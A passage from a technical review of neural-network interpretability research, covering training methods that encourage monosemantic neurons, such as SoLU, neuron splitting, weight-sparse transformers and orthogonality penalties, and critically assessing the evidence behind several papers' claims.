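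The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had small positive biases. As in the earlier toy models, a negative bias helps filter out interference. Random directions of length 1 in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/8, so eight other features active at random strengths between 0 and 1 typically change a reading by about 0.2. In one trained network, each monosemantic neuron stayed at zero until its feature reached a strength of about 0.4. When p was 1/256, interference was rarer and this threshold fell to about 0.3.

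Jermyn and colleagues used this pattern to steer training:

1. They started all biases near −1, so that no neuron activated.
2. Without activations there is no gradient to learn from, so they applied weight decay to the biases alone. This moved the biases slowly towards zero until some neurons responded and ordinary training took over.
3. They switched the decay off for the second half of training, so that the final network was a minimum of the original loss.

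Networks trained this way were highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, and their loss was comparable to that of normally trained networks. The best network trained with an L1 penalty was about as monosemantic and had a similar loss. But a stronger L1 penalty raised the loss, and a weaker one left more neurons polysemantic.

With 16 to 128 neurons, negative initial biases made no detectable difference to the loss. With 256 to 512, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse, and with more than 512, they did slightly better. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that one neuron per feature is the natural solution when there are enough neurons, and that polysemantic neurons result from having too few.

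Even the most monosemantic networks kept a small group of highly polysemantic neurons. There were 33 when the input had 32 dimensions, 65 when it had 64 and 130 when it had 128. Together, these neurons add a weak, almost linear copy of the input to the output. This raises each estimate slightly, which reduces the average error because a weak reading sometimes comes from a real feature. Forcing every neuron to be monosemantic would remove this correction.

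The method also depends on sparse features. As the average number of active features approached the number of input dimensions, monosemantic neurons became rarer, and at twice that number almost none remained. In a harder task, where the network had to output absolute values, the biases had to both start negative and decay slowly, which makes training longer.

Extra neurons require more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset this by giving each neuron only a random subset of the possible connections from the start of training. Leaving out even a modest fraction of the connections raised the loss so much that fully connected layers did better with the same amount of computation.

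### SoLU

Three months before the toy models appeared, many of the same researchers had tried to encourage clean neurons in full-sized transformers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in the MLP blocks with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

The softmax of a list replaces each entry xᵢ with exp(xᵢ) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all entries, so the results are positive and add up to 1. SoLU then multiplies each original entry by its share. Large entries get most of the total and suppress the rest, as these examples with four neurons show:

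| Input | Softmax shares | SoLU output |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

In the first row, the large entries go from 4 times to about 80 times the size of the small ones. The other two inputs both have length 4. The one along a single neuron's axis keeps 95% of its length, while the one spread over four neurons keeps 25%. A network that spreads a feature over many neurons therefore gets a weaker signal from it.

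SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones that were 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more. Elhage and colleagues then followed the SoLU with a LayerNorm, which subtracts a list's average from each number in it and divides the result by the list's standard deviation. With this change, the models matched ordinary ones 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. This held from one layer up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. On seven further tests, neither kind of model was consistently better.

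Some of the researchers examined 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on the texts that activated each neuron most and marked it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. In the 64-layer models, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. In a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU, the share was about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models.

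### What LayerNorm let back in

The LayerNorm that restored performance also undoes some of the suppression. Suppose one input to the SoLU is (4, 0, 0, 0) and another is (1, 1, 0, 0), which uses two neurons. After the SoLU, the first has length 3.79 and the second about 0.52. After the LayerNorm, both have length 2. A feature spread over several neurons can be small enough to overlook in the SoLU activations and still reach the next layer at full strength, unless a neuron-aligned feature is active at the same time and dominates the activations.

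Elhage and colleagues looked for such hidden features in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One of them checked whether about a thousand examples fitted this description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but the effect was large, and we would expect it if some features bypass the clean neurons.

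"Softmax Linear Units" describes the recovery in performance as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition over other explanations of polysemantic neurons. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers originally added the LayerNorm thinking it might correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, which could also explain part of the recovery.

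A more serious problem is that the interpretability scores rely on each neuron's strongest activations, which SoLU amplifies. In a note added later, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had become more pessimistic about this measure and that it is probably a poor guide for designing monosemantic models. The study is still good evidence that the activation function changes which features line up with neurons, but it does not show that the models had less superposition overall. SoLU has since been used in small vision models, which the next section covers.

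### Splitting neurons without adding connections

Adding neurons to a network gives it more neurons to divide its features among, but it normally adds weights too. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) added neurons while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. They trained a network until it had nearly converged, replaced each neuron with two or four copies, and divided the original neuron's inputs among the copies so that no two shared an input. They then removed the smallest weights to offset the extra output connections, and resumed training.

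Their clearest test has 32 on/off inputs in eight groups of four. The network has to report whether at least one group is completely on, so each group acts as a feature. The original network has 8 neurons with 32 inputs each, or 256 input weights. Splitting every neuron in two gives 16 neurons with 16 inputs each, which is again 256. After equal training, the accuracies were:

| Network | Test accuracy |
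|---|---|
| Original, 8 neurons | 78.7% |
| Split at random, 16 neurons | 88.7% |
| Split with each group kept together, 16 neurons | 99.4% |

Random splitting helps because two groups can interfere within a neuron only if that neuron receives the inputs of both. If each of the eight inputs goes to one of two copies at random, all eight land on the same copy with probability 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1/128. But a neuron can detect a group by itself only if it receives all four of the group's inputs, and the probability that one of an original neuron's two copies does so is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 1/8. With eight original neurons, a group has about a one-in-three chance of being divided in all of them. This probably explains much of the gap between the two kinds of split.

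On image classification, random splits did about as well as splits based on estimated features, and both beat the original networks. Kong and colleagues conclude that reducing collisions matters more than assigning features precisely, but add that their estimates probably missed the true features. The gains were largest in networks with few neurons. On CIFAR-100, splitting each neuron of a 32-neuron classifier into four made it as accurate as an unsplit network with 1.2 times as many nonzero weights.

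Kong and colleagues also found higher feature capacities and less similar neurons after splitting. This is partly a result of the method, because copies with no inputs in common start with weight vectors at right angles, and the layer's added dimensions can raise total capacity. A control experiment is better evidence that separation matters. Networks with the same numbers of neurons and nonzero weights, but with copies that could share inputs, generally did worse.

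Unlike a penalty on overlap, which forces features to compete for the same space, this method creates more room. It also avoids the failure that Jermyn and colleagues saw with random connections, perhaps because it starts from a network that has already learned its features. It requires computing and storing more activations, and it needs hardware that handles scattered weights efficiently. Kong and colleagues tested only small networks and present the method as a proof of concept.

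### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) removed connections on a much larger scale in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually reduced the number. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations, but less strictly, allowing one in four to be nonzero.

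With so few connections, each neuron can read from and write to only a few positions in the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many positions would use up connections that the model needs elsewhere.

Gao and colleagues measured the result on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could perform it while everything else was held at its average activation. In the sparse model, these parts had about one-sixteenth as many connections as in an ordinary model with a similar training loss. Removing only these parts from the full model severely damaged its performance on the tasks.

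The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The second neuron stores two alternatives in opposite directions, so even this very clean circuit has features that share a dimension, though without interference. The toy models did the same with features that never occur together.

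On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition among small groups of neurons may be useful in itself, or that much wider models would get rid of it.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At a given total size, keeping fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Increasing the total size while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, which agrees with the results of Kong and colleagues. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

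They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. If this works for more complex behavior, researchers could study an efficient ordinary model through a sparse one, but so far the evidence comes from two simple tasks.

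Single weights also seem easier to explain in such models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

### Experts instead of shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that the real limit on a model is computation rather than the number of neurons. If only active neurons required computation, a model could replace a polysemantic neuron with several dedicated ones and use about the same amount of computation, since rare features are seldom active together. Mixture-of-experts models partly work this way, because each token uses only a few of the experts. Elhage and colleagues therefore predicted that these models would have less superposition.

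*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* supports the prediction. Models that activated a smaller share of their experts had less superposition within each expert. Neither feature sparsity nor feature importance caused abrupt changes in how features were stored, unlike in the toy models of the third section. The experts also specialised in coherent combinations of features, but only with suitable starting weights.

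*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested language models with probes like those Gurnee and colleagues used, which detect a concept from a limited number of neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron often detected a concept nearly as well as many neurons did. In ordinary models, single neurons did much worse, and some concepts remained hard to detect.

This evidence is less direct. A successful single-neuron probe shows that one neuron is enough to detect the concept in the test texts, but that neuron may respond to other things elsewhere. As the previous section explained, sorting tokens among experts can also make neurons look more selective than they are. Adding experts takes little extra computation, but the model still has to store all their weights.

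### Does monosemanticity help or hurt performance?

Two groups disagree about whether training should encourage monosemantic neurons. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, proposed that large models perform well partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. When they switched off neurons for French in Pythia models of three sizes, the loss on French text rose less in the larger models. They then tried to reduce monosemanticity directly.

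Their score for a neuron is

(z − z̄)² / S²,

where z is its current activation and z̄ and S² are the mean and variance of its past activations. The score is high when a neuron responds rarely and strongly. It does not depend on how many features cause the response. For a neuron that is on (at 1) with probability p and otherwise off, the score when it is on is (1 − p)/p:

| Neuron responds to | p | Score when on |
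|---|---|---|
| One feature, present in 1% of inputs | 0.01 | 99 |
| Two unrelated features, each present in 1% | 0.02 | 49 |
| One feature, present in 20% | 0.2 | 4 |

The polysemantic neuron in the second row scores much higher than the monosemantic one in the third. The score therefore measures how rare a response is, which is only loosely related to how many meanings a neuron has.

For each batch of training data, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the highest-scoring neuron with its average, so later layers didn't receive its actual activation. Suppose the neuron's average is 1 and its current activation is 7. The later layers receive 1, although 7 would be more useful, so training pushes the output up. With a simple replacement, this could raise the neuron's activation before replacement from 7 to 8. Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the gradient, which lowered that activation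 towards 6 instead.

The gains were small. The language model BERT's average score on a set of language tests rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 with tuned settings. Of three sizes of an image classifier, two improved, from 80.9% to 81.1% and from 83.2% to 83.4%, and the third stayed at 85.1%. Wang and colleagues report that the improvements are statistically significant, but it is doubtful that reduced monosemanticity caused them. The simple replacements gave the two smaller classifiers nearly the same gains, even though Wang and colleagues' analysis shows that these replacements do not reduce the monosemanticity score and may raise it.

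Wang and colleagues measured the change in the score only in the largest classifier, where the untuned method did not improve accuracy. Each update lowered the score by 0.013% on average, compared with 0.003% in ordinary training. They attribute the small decrease to a low learning rate, and many such steps could add up. Another possible explanation for the gains is that replacing outputs acts like dropout, which switches off random neurons during training so that a network doesn't rely too much on any one of them.

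Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity*, dispute the claim that larger models are less monosemantic. They used a different proxy for monosemanticity, the product of a neuron's input bias and the length of its input weight vector, and found no consistent relation with size. By this measure, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model was more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion one, but the 1-billion model was less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one. GPT-2 models showed no consistent relation either.

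They then studied how a model changes during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses to favour the one people prefer. In GPT-2 models, DPO raised the proxy in the earlier layers. Llama models have no biases, so Yan and colleagues instead measured how dissimilar the activations for different inputs were. DPO increased this dissimilarity too. Penalising similarity increased it further and improved the results of preference training, so they concluded that training should encourage monosemanticity.

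But dissimilar activations do not imply monosemantic neurons. The 45° rotation in the first section makes monosemantic neurons polysemantic but leaves the activations for different inputs exactly as dissimilar as before. Yan and colleagues' mathematical argument for the measure is about overlap between directions, which such a rotation also leaves unchanged. The penalty can also discourage useful features, because two French texts should have similar activations if the model represents "written in French".

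The two results are therefore compatible. Wang and colleagues discouraged rare, strong responses while fine-tuning fairly small models, and they also trained one rain-forecasting model this way from an earlier stage. Yan and colleagues discouraged similar activations during preference training of much larger models. Wang and colleagues' method was hard to apply to pretraining and larger models, so *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) adapted it for pretraining models about 30 times larger than theirs. These results don't settle whether monosemantic neurons help, because neither group counted the features that each neuron responds to. Jermyn and colleagues could count them because they had generated the features themselves, and in their networks, whether monosemantic neurons helped depended on the number of neurons available.

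## Suppressing interference in vision models with few parameters

Image classifiers for phones and microcontrollers have few neurons, so we might expect them to rely heavily on sharing neurons between concepts. In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) tested several compact designs with SoLU, the activation function from the last section that amplifies large activations and suppresses small ones. Some designs lost nearly half their accuracy and others almost none. Hollard and colleagues concluded that the designs that lost little accuracy need less interference, and that such designs scale better below about 1.5 million parameters.

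### Three compact blocks

A layer of an image network holds a list of numbers for each position in a grid over the image. Each place in the list is a channel, the counterpart of a neuron. A channel's values over the whole grid are its feature map.

An ordinary convolution computes each output channel from a small patch of every input channel. With 3 × 3 patches and 128 channels in and out, this takes 9 × 128 × 128, or about 147,000 weights. MobileNetV1, introduced in *MobileNets* (2017), instead filters each channel separately with a depthwise convolution, then mixes the channels at each position with a pointwise convolution. Together, the two convolutions need about 17,500 weights.

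Later designs arrange these operations in blocks that increase or reduce the number of channels. Each block adds its output to its input, as transformer blocks do.

| Block | Network | Order of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted | MobileNetV2 and V3 | Widen, depthwise, narrow |
| Sandglass | MobileNeXt | Depthwise, narrow, widen, depthwise |
| ConvNeXt-like | ConvNeXt | Depthwise, widen, narrow |

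*MobileNetV2* (Sandler, Howard and colleagues, 2018) introduced the inverted block, which usually widens the list sixfold. *Rethinking Bottleneck Structure for Efficient Mobile Network Design* (2020) introduced the sandglass block, which connects the wide lists instead of the narrow ones, to preserve more information between blocks and make training easier. For Hollard and colleagues, the main difference is that the inverted block runs its depthwise convolution on the widened list, while the other two blocks run theirs on a list as wide as the block's input.

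The blocks also normalise their activations differently. BatchNorm standardises each channel using its mean and variance over a batch of images, whereas LayerNorm uses only values from a single image. The inverted block applies BatchNorm after each of its three convolutions, and the sandglass block after each of its four. The ConvNeXt-like block applies LayerNorm once, after the depthwise convolution.

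### Adding SoLU to a shared network

The published networks differ in much more than their blocks, so Hollard and colleagues put each kind of block into the same test network. It follows the layout of ConvNeXt, with 18 blocks in four stages of 3, 3, 9 and 3. The layers before and between the stages are the same in every version. They trained every version on CIFAR-10 with the same settings. They report that the networks behaved the same way on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and that using other learning rates and optimizers did not change the main findings.

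If F(x) is what a block computes from its input x, the block normally outputs F(x) + x. The modified block outputs

LayerNorm(SoLU(F(x))) + x.

SoLU therefore acts on everything a block writes, just before the addition. The aim was to limit interference without removing it completely. Accuracy fell by these amounts:

| Block | With BatchNorm | With LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted | Nearly 50% | 17% |
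| Sandglass | 42% | 4% |
| ConvNeXt-like | 6% | About 1% |

Hollard and colleagues do not specify whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy. They also don't mention repeated runs, random seeds or error bars. At least some of the figures are averages over several network sizes. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference as large as 42% against 4%, but it could easily explain the order of the three smallest drops.

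The paper concludes from the table that BatchNorm amplifies interference. It also concludes that depthwise convolutions should run at the width of the block's input, because the inverted block does poorly even with LayerNorm. But the sandglass block also follows this rule and still loses 42% with BatchNorm, so the rule isn't enough by itself. The three blocks also differ in how many normalisation steps and activation functions they have, and the ConvNeXt-like version with BatchNorm used a different activation function. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of the depthwise convolution's position.

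### What else SoLU changes

In this position, SoLU does at least two things besides suppressing interference. If any of them affects performance, the drops don't measure the effect of suppression alone.

First, SoLU treats positive and negative numbers very differently. Suppose a block with four channels needs to raise the first and lower the second by the same amount:

| Block computes | LayerNorm alone | SoLU, then LayerNorm |
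|---|---|---|
| (4, −4, 0, 0) | (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (0.4, −0.4, 0, 0) | (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) | (1.63, −1.11, −0.26, −0.26) |

In the first row, SoLU makes the second channel indistinguishable from the two that should stay at zero. The block can no longer subtract from one channel while adding strongly to another, even if each channel carries a single feature and the features don't interfere.

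Second, the added LayerNorm gives nearly every update the same overall size, apart from learned scales that are the same for all inputs, whereas an ordinary block can change one image a lot and another hardly at all. Testing the LayerNorm without SoLU would show how much this matters, but Hollard and colleagues don't report that test.

The second row of the table suggests another reason why ConvNeXt might be unaffected. When a block's outputs are small, the softmax shares are nearly equal, so SoLU shrinks all channels by about the same factor and the LayerNorm restores their size. SoLU therefore has little effect on small outputs. The ConvNeXt-like block can easily produce small outputs because it ends in a convolution with no normalisation after it. The original inverted and sandglass blocks end in BatchNorm, which initially gives every channel a standard deviation of 1. This explanation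 doesn't cover the sandglass block with LayerNorm, which lost only 4% even though it presumably also standardises its outputs just before SoLU.

Older evidence also suggests that any non-linear function is harmful at the end of an inverted block. Sandler and colleagues left out the activation function there because including it reduced accuracy by several percent. A ReLU sets some channels to zero, and a narrow list has few other channels to preserve the lost information. This may explain part of the damage to the inverted block, but it can't explain all of it, because the drop was much larger than several percent and the ConvNeXt-like block also ends by narrowing its list.

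### Feature maps that became more alike

Hollard and colleagues also examined whether SoLU had made the features more orthogonal. They took the feature map Xᵢ of each channel, rescaled it to length 1 and calculated its dot product with every other map:

Oᵢⱼ = X̂ᵢ · X̂ⱼ.

They interpret a score of 0 as two orthogonal features and a score of 1 as two features that share the same direction.

In the original version of MobileNetV3, most feature maps were close to orthogonal, with scores between 0 and 0.5. SoLU was meant to suppress interference, but it made the feature maps more alike by the researchers' own measure, so greater orthogonality can't have caused the loss of accuracy.

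Hollard and colleagues attribute the increase to how SoLU responds to combined inputs. In a layer of four neurons with three at zero, an input of 2 to the fourth gives an output of 1.42, while an input of 4 gives 3.79, more than twice as much. If two features share a neuron and contribute 2 each, its output when both are present is larger than the sum of its outputs for each alone, which makes the two harder to separate.

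The other blocks behaved differently. ConvNeXt's feature maps were mostly orthogonal with or without SoLU. In MobileNeXt with BatchNorm, more than half of the layers had aligned maps without SoLU, and adding it disrupted the alignment. With LayerNorm, adding SoLU changed little. Hollard and colleagues had expected SoLU to push features into the same direction in every design, but changed their minds after seeing the MobileNeXt results.

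The scores of the original networks do not predict which ones SoLU will damage. MobileNetV3 and ConvNeXt both start with mostly orthogonal maps, but MobileNetV3 loses nearly half its accuracy and ConvNeXt loses about 1%. Hollard and colleagues infer that MobileNetV3 depends on the small overlaps that remain, while ConvNeXt's features are already separate enough. This argument is partly circular, because the main evidence that a design depends on interference is that SoLU damages it.

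A further problem is that Oᵢⱼ compares channels, and channels are not features. The scores can be wrong in both directions, as two codes from the first section show:

- In the 45° rotation, two features have orthogonal directions, but each neuron responds to both. If one feature is active at one grid position with strength 3 and the other at a second position with strength 1, the two feature maps are proportional to (3, −1) and (3, 1). Their score is 0.8, although nothing interferes.
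- In the 120° code, three colours share two neurons. If each colour is active alone at one position with strength 1, the maps are the two rows of the code's matrix, which are orthogonal. Their score is 0, although every pair of colours overlaps.

Hollard and colleagues would need to know the feature directions to measure interference, and there is little reason to think that each channel carries one feature. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) traced single channels of four convolutional networks back to the image and found that those in deep layers retained the content of the whole scene. The changes in Oᵢⱼ are good evidence that SoLU reorganised the channels of some networks, but they don't show whether the features overlapped more or less.

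### From damage to a design rule

The experiments so far support only the conclusion that SoLU severely damages some compact blocks and barely affects others. If the damaged blocks do depend on interference, the natural interpretation is that SoLU harms them by suppressing interference that is useful to them. Hollard and colleagues instead argue that this dependence is a weakness in very small networks, where interference becomes ineffective, so designs that need less of it should scale better.

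To test this, Hollard and colleagues built NoDepth, a variant of the inverted block that runs its depthwise convolution at the input's width, uses LayerNorm and has a bypass that keeps all the channels from the first widening step. Its feature maps had roughly the same alignment with and without SoLU. On ImageNet, it performed about as well as MobileNetV1 at the smallest sizes but scaled better, and at larger sizes it also outperformed MobileNetV2 and V3. They present these results as a graph and do not state the accuracies. They describe the block as a proof of concept because its many rearrangements of channels make it inefficient to run.

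NoDepth shows that a block designed along these lines can work, but it combines several changes, so its performance could come from the bypass or from the extra computation. It only matched a 2017 design in the range the claim covers.

The rest of the argument depends on how published networks scale. Hollard and colleagues write that, at 1.5 million parameters, MobileNetV1 is 13.9 percentage points more accurate than MobileNetV3 on ImageNet. But their own table gives MobileNetV1 63.7% with 1.3 million parameters and MobileNetV3 58% with 1.6 million, a difference of 5.7 points. The 13.9-point gap probably refers to a smaller MobileNetV3 with 1.4 million parameters, which *MicroNet* (2021) lists at 49.8%, 13.9 points below 63.7%.

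Even if that is the right comparison, the MobileNetV1 does about 12 times as much computation as the MobileNetV3 with a similar number of parameters. The smaller MobileNetV3 uses 12 million multiply-add operations per image. The MobileNetV1 with 63.7% accuracy is the half-width version, and halving the width cuts the original 575 million operations to about a quarter, or roughly 144 million. *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) describes a network tuned for speed on phones, so its poor result is unsurprising when only parameters are compared.

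The final classifier may matter even more. When Sandler and colleagues made smaller versions of MobileNetV2, they thinned every layer except the last convolution, which kept its 1,280 channels. MobileNetV1 thins every layer. With 1,000 classes, this has a large effect on where the parameters go:

| Network | All parameters | Final classifier | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1, half width | 1.3 million | 0.51 million | 0.8 million |
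| MobileNetV2, smallest listed | 1.7 million | 1.28 million | 0.4 million |

The smaller MobileNetV1 thus has about twice as many parameters for finding features in the image. MobileNetV3 has a similar problem. In the full-width version of its small model, the last two layers contain about 1.6 million of the 2.5 million parameters. The poor scaling of V2 and V3 could therefore come largely from their classifiers rather than from interference inside the blocks.

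Other entries in the table by Hollard and colleagues also fit their explanation poorly. The only networks listed below 1.5 million parameters are two sizes of MobileNetV1 and a MobileViT, which combines MobileNet blocks with a transformer's attention. The MobileViT reaches 69% with 1.3 million parameters, so MobileNetV1 is not the best design at that size. MobileNeXt, whose sandglass blocks lost 42% with SoLU, reaches 72% with 2.5 million parameters, while MobileNetV1 reaches 68.4% with 2.6 million. These two networks are larger than those the claim covers, but MobileNeXt shows that a design can be very sensitive to SoLU and still use its parameters well.

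Hollard and colleagues also list MobileNetV1 among the designs that SoLU affects less, but they report no SoLU result for it. MobileNetV1 has no additions between blocks, so their modification would not apply to it directly. This leaves a gap in the argument, because the evidence of damage comes from blocks in the shared network, while that of scaling comes mostly from published networks with different classifiers and training. A direct test would be to train each block at several small sizes in the shared network, with the same classifier and several random seeds, and compare the accuracies without SoLU.

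### Spreading the same weights over more neurons

Kong and colleagues give better evidence that small networks suffer from interference. They split each neuron into several with separate inputs while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. They ran five trials of each logical task and ten of each image task, and tested the differences for statistical significance. In some of the image tests, the split network was twice as accurate as the original.

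Networks with few neurons gained the most from splitting, which fits the idea that wider networks have less interference to remove. Small networks might benefit for some other reason, so Kong and colleagues trained on more of the CIFAR-100 classes as they widened the network. The gains then stayed considerably larger than with a fixed number of classes. At any given width, splitting helped more with more classes. The number of features per neuron therefore seems to matter more than the size of the network, although the number of classes is only a rough guide to the number of features.

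Most of these tests kept the image encoder fixed and split only the classifier on top of it. In one experiment, Kong and colleagues trained a small convolutional network together with the classifier, and splitting the classifier still improved accuracy at every width they tried. They did not split the convolutions, so these results do not establish that splitting the blocks of a MobileNet would help.

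Kong and colleagues gave the features more neurons without changing the activation function. SoLU instead keeps the number of neurons the same and makes weak signals harder to use, so evidence that adding neurons helps small networks is not evidence that SoLU would.

### Compressing a network with clean neurons

Distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one, is another way to study what a network loses when its concepts are separated. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations for each token. The model's neurons were much easier to interpret than those of ordinary models. An AI model given a description of a neuron could tell whether a text would activate it 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary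 model with the same loss. Guessing would give 50%.

That ordinary model had only 1,024 neurons per layer. A layer's neurons have about 4.2 million weights in the sparse model and 0.5 million in the ordinary one, so the model with cleaner neurons used about eight times as many weights to reach the same loss. If separation were the efficient choice for networks with few parameters, we would expect it to use fewer weights. But limiting a layer to eight active neurons restricts it in other ways too, and all the models used the same random seed.

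Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the output of one sparse layer, which it did with a normalised error of about 8%. To see how the smaller layer represented the sparse layer's neurons, they measured the average activity of each small-layer neuron when a given sparse-layer neuron was active. About 20 small-layer neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with one sparse-layer neuron, and about 150 sparse-layer neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with one small-layer neuron. These figures are consistent, because the sparse layer has 8 neurons for every small-layer neuron and each is spread over about 20, which gives 160.

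One neuron in the smaller layer combined four unrelated functions, including predicting body parts after "own" and time expressions after "upon". Original neurons that were often active together tended to share small-layer neurons, so some of the 150 may be related. This resembles the merging of correlated features in the toy models. The smaller layer's weights were partly a blend of the originals. The average of the original neurons' weight vectors, weighted by each one's share of a small-layer neuron's activity, had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that neuron's own weight vector, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

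Here compression produced shared neurons in a network trained on real text, and the network was still fairly accurate. Korznikov and colleagues did not train a second small layer with a penalty on sharing, so the experiment does not measure how much accuracy the smaller layer would lose if its neurons had to stay separate. Their results do not necessarily conflict with those of Kong and colleagues, who offset the weights of extra neurons by giving each neuron fewer inputs. In the sparse language model, every neuron kept all of its inputs, so each additional neuron added its full set of weights.

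## Orthogonal weights, disentangled latents and orthogonal dictionaries

The last two sections mostly covered methods that give each neuron fewer features. Other methods separate the weight vectors of a layer, the latent variables of a generative model, or the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Only separating the weight vectors or the latent variables changes the network that performs the task.

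### A penalty on the weights

Each neuron in a layer takes the dot product of its inputs with its own weight vector. Let W be the matrix whose n columns are these weight vectors, with one row for each of the m inputs. The usual orthogonality penalty, which researchers add to the training loss, is

λ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It pushes every weight vector towards length 1 and every pair towards a right angle. The original purpose was stable training. A square orthogonal matrix leaves the length of every vector unchanged, both for the activations going forward and for the gradients coming back. If each of 100 layers instead stretched a signal by 1.1, it would grow about 14,000-fold, and if each shrank it by 0.9, almost nothing would be left.

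The penalty is the same expression as the loss of the linear toy model in the second section, so with more columns than rows its minimum is n − m rather than zero. Bansal, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?*, call this a flaw, but a constant minimum has no effect on training. As with the toy model's loss, a suitably shortened version of the overlapping colour code reaches the minimum, and so does dropping a colour. The penalty therefore only makes the rows of a wide matrix orthogonal and of length 1, and doesn't remove overlap between its columns.

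This follows from an identity that holds for any W:

‖WᵀW − I‖² = ‖WWᵀ − I‖² + n − m,

because WᵀW and WWᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. The identity also undermines one of Bansal and colleagues' conclusions. They tried a "double" penalty that adds the row and column versions, found that it often did worse, and inferred that orthogonality matters more between columns than between rows. But the double penalty is just the original one with λ doubled. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, their ResNeXt classifier had an error of 18.53% without a penalty, 17.59% with the column version and 19.78% with the double one. That difference can only come from the penalty's strength or from chance.

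They had more success with a third version, which penalises only the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW − I in absolute value. These are the errors on CIFAR-100:

| Penalty | ResNet-110 | Wide ResNet | ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.42% | 20.50% | 18.53% |
| ‖WᵀW − I‖² | 25.01% | 18.56% | 17.59% |
| Largest eigenvalue only | 25.14% | 18.19% | 16.99% |

The biggest gain was in the Wide ResNet, which is built from 3 × 3 convolutions. If such a convolution has 160 input and 160 output channels, each filter has 1,440 weights, so W has 1,440 rows and only 160 columns. All the filters can then be orthogonal, so the penalty can remove overlap without dropping anything. The best evidence for the penalty thus comes from a network where the vectors it separates don't outnumber their dimensions.

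Orthogonal filters do not make the convolution itself orthogonal, because neighbouring patches of an image share pixels. *Deep Isometric Learning for Visual Recognition* (2020) makes this distinction and reports that the orthogonality penalty alone was not enough to train very deep networks without residual connections.

The penalty also seems to help mainly at the start. Bansal and colleagues weakened it in stages and switched it off after 120 epochs (passes through the training data). Without this schedule, the Wide ResNet's error on CIFAR-100 was 0.90 percentage points higher, though still lower than without any penalty. They suggest that strict orthogonality leaves too little flexibility for the final adjustments.

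### Soft and hard constraints

A penalty is a soft constraint, but a network can also be trained with a hard constraint that keeps the matrix orthogonal at every step. *Orthogonal Weight Normalization* (2017) introduced one for image classifiers and warned that it may reduce what a network can represent if it is not deep enough. The method's error on the Wide ResNet was 18.76%, slightly worse than either penalty in the table, but Bansal and colleagues took that figure from the 2017 paper instead of running both methods themselves.

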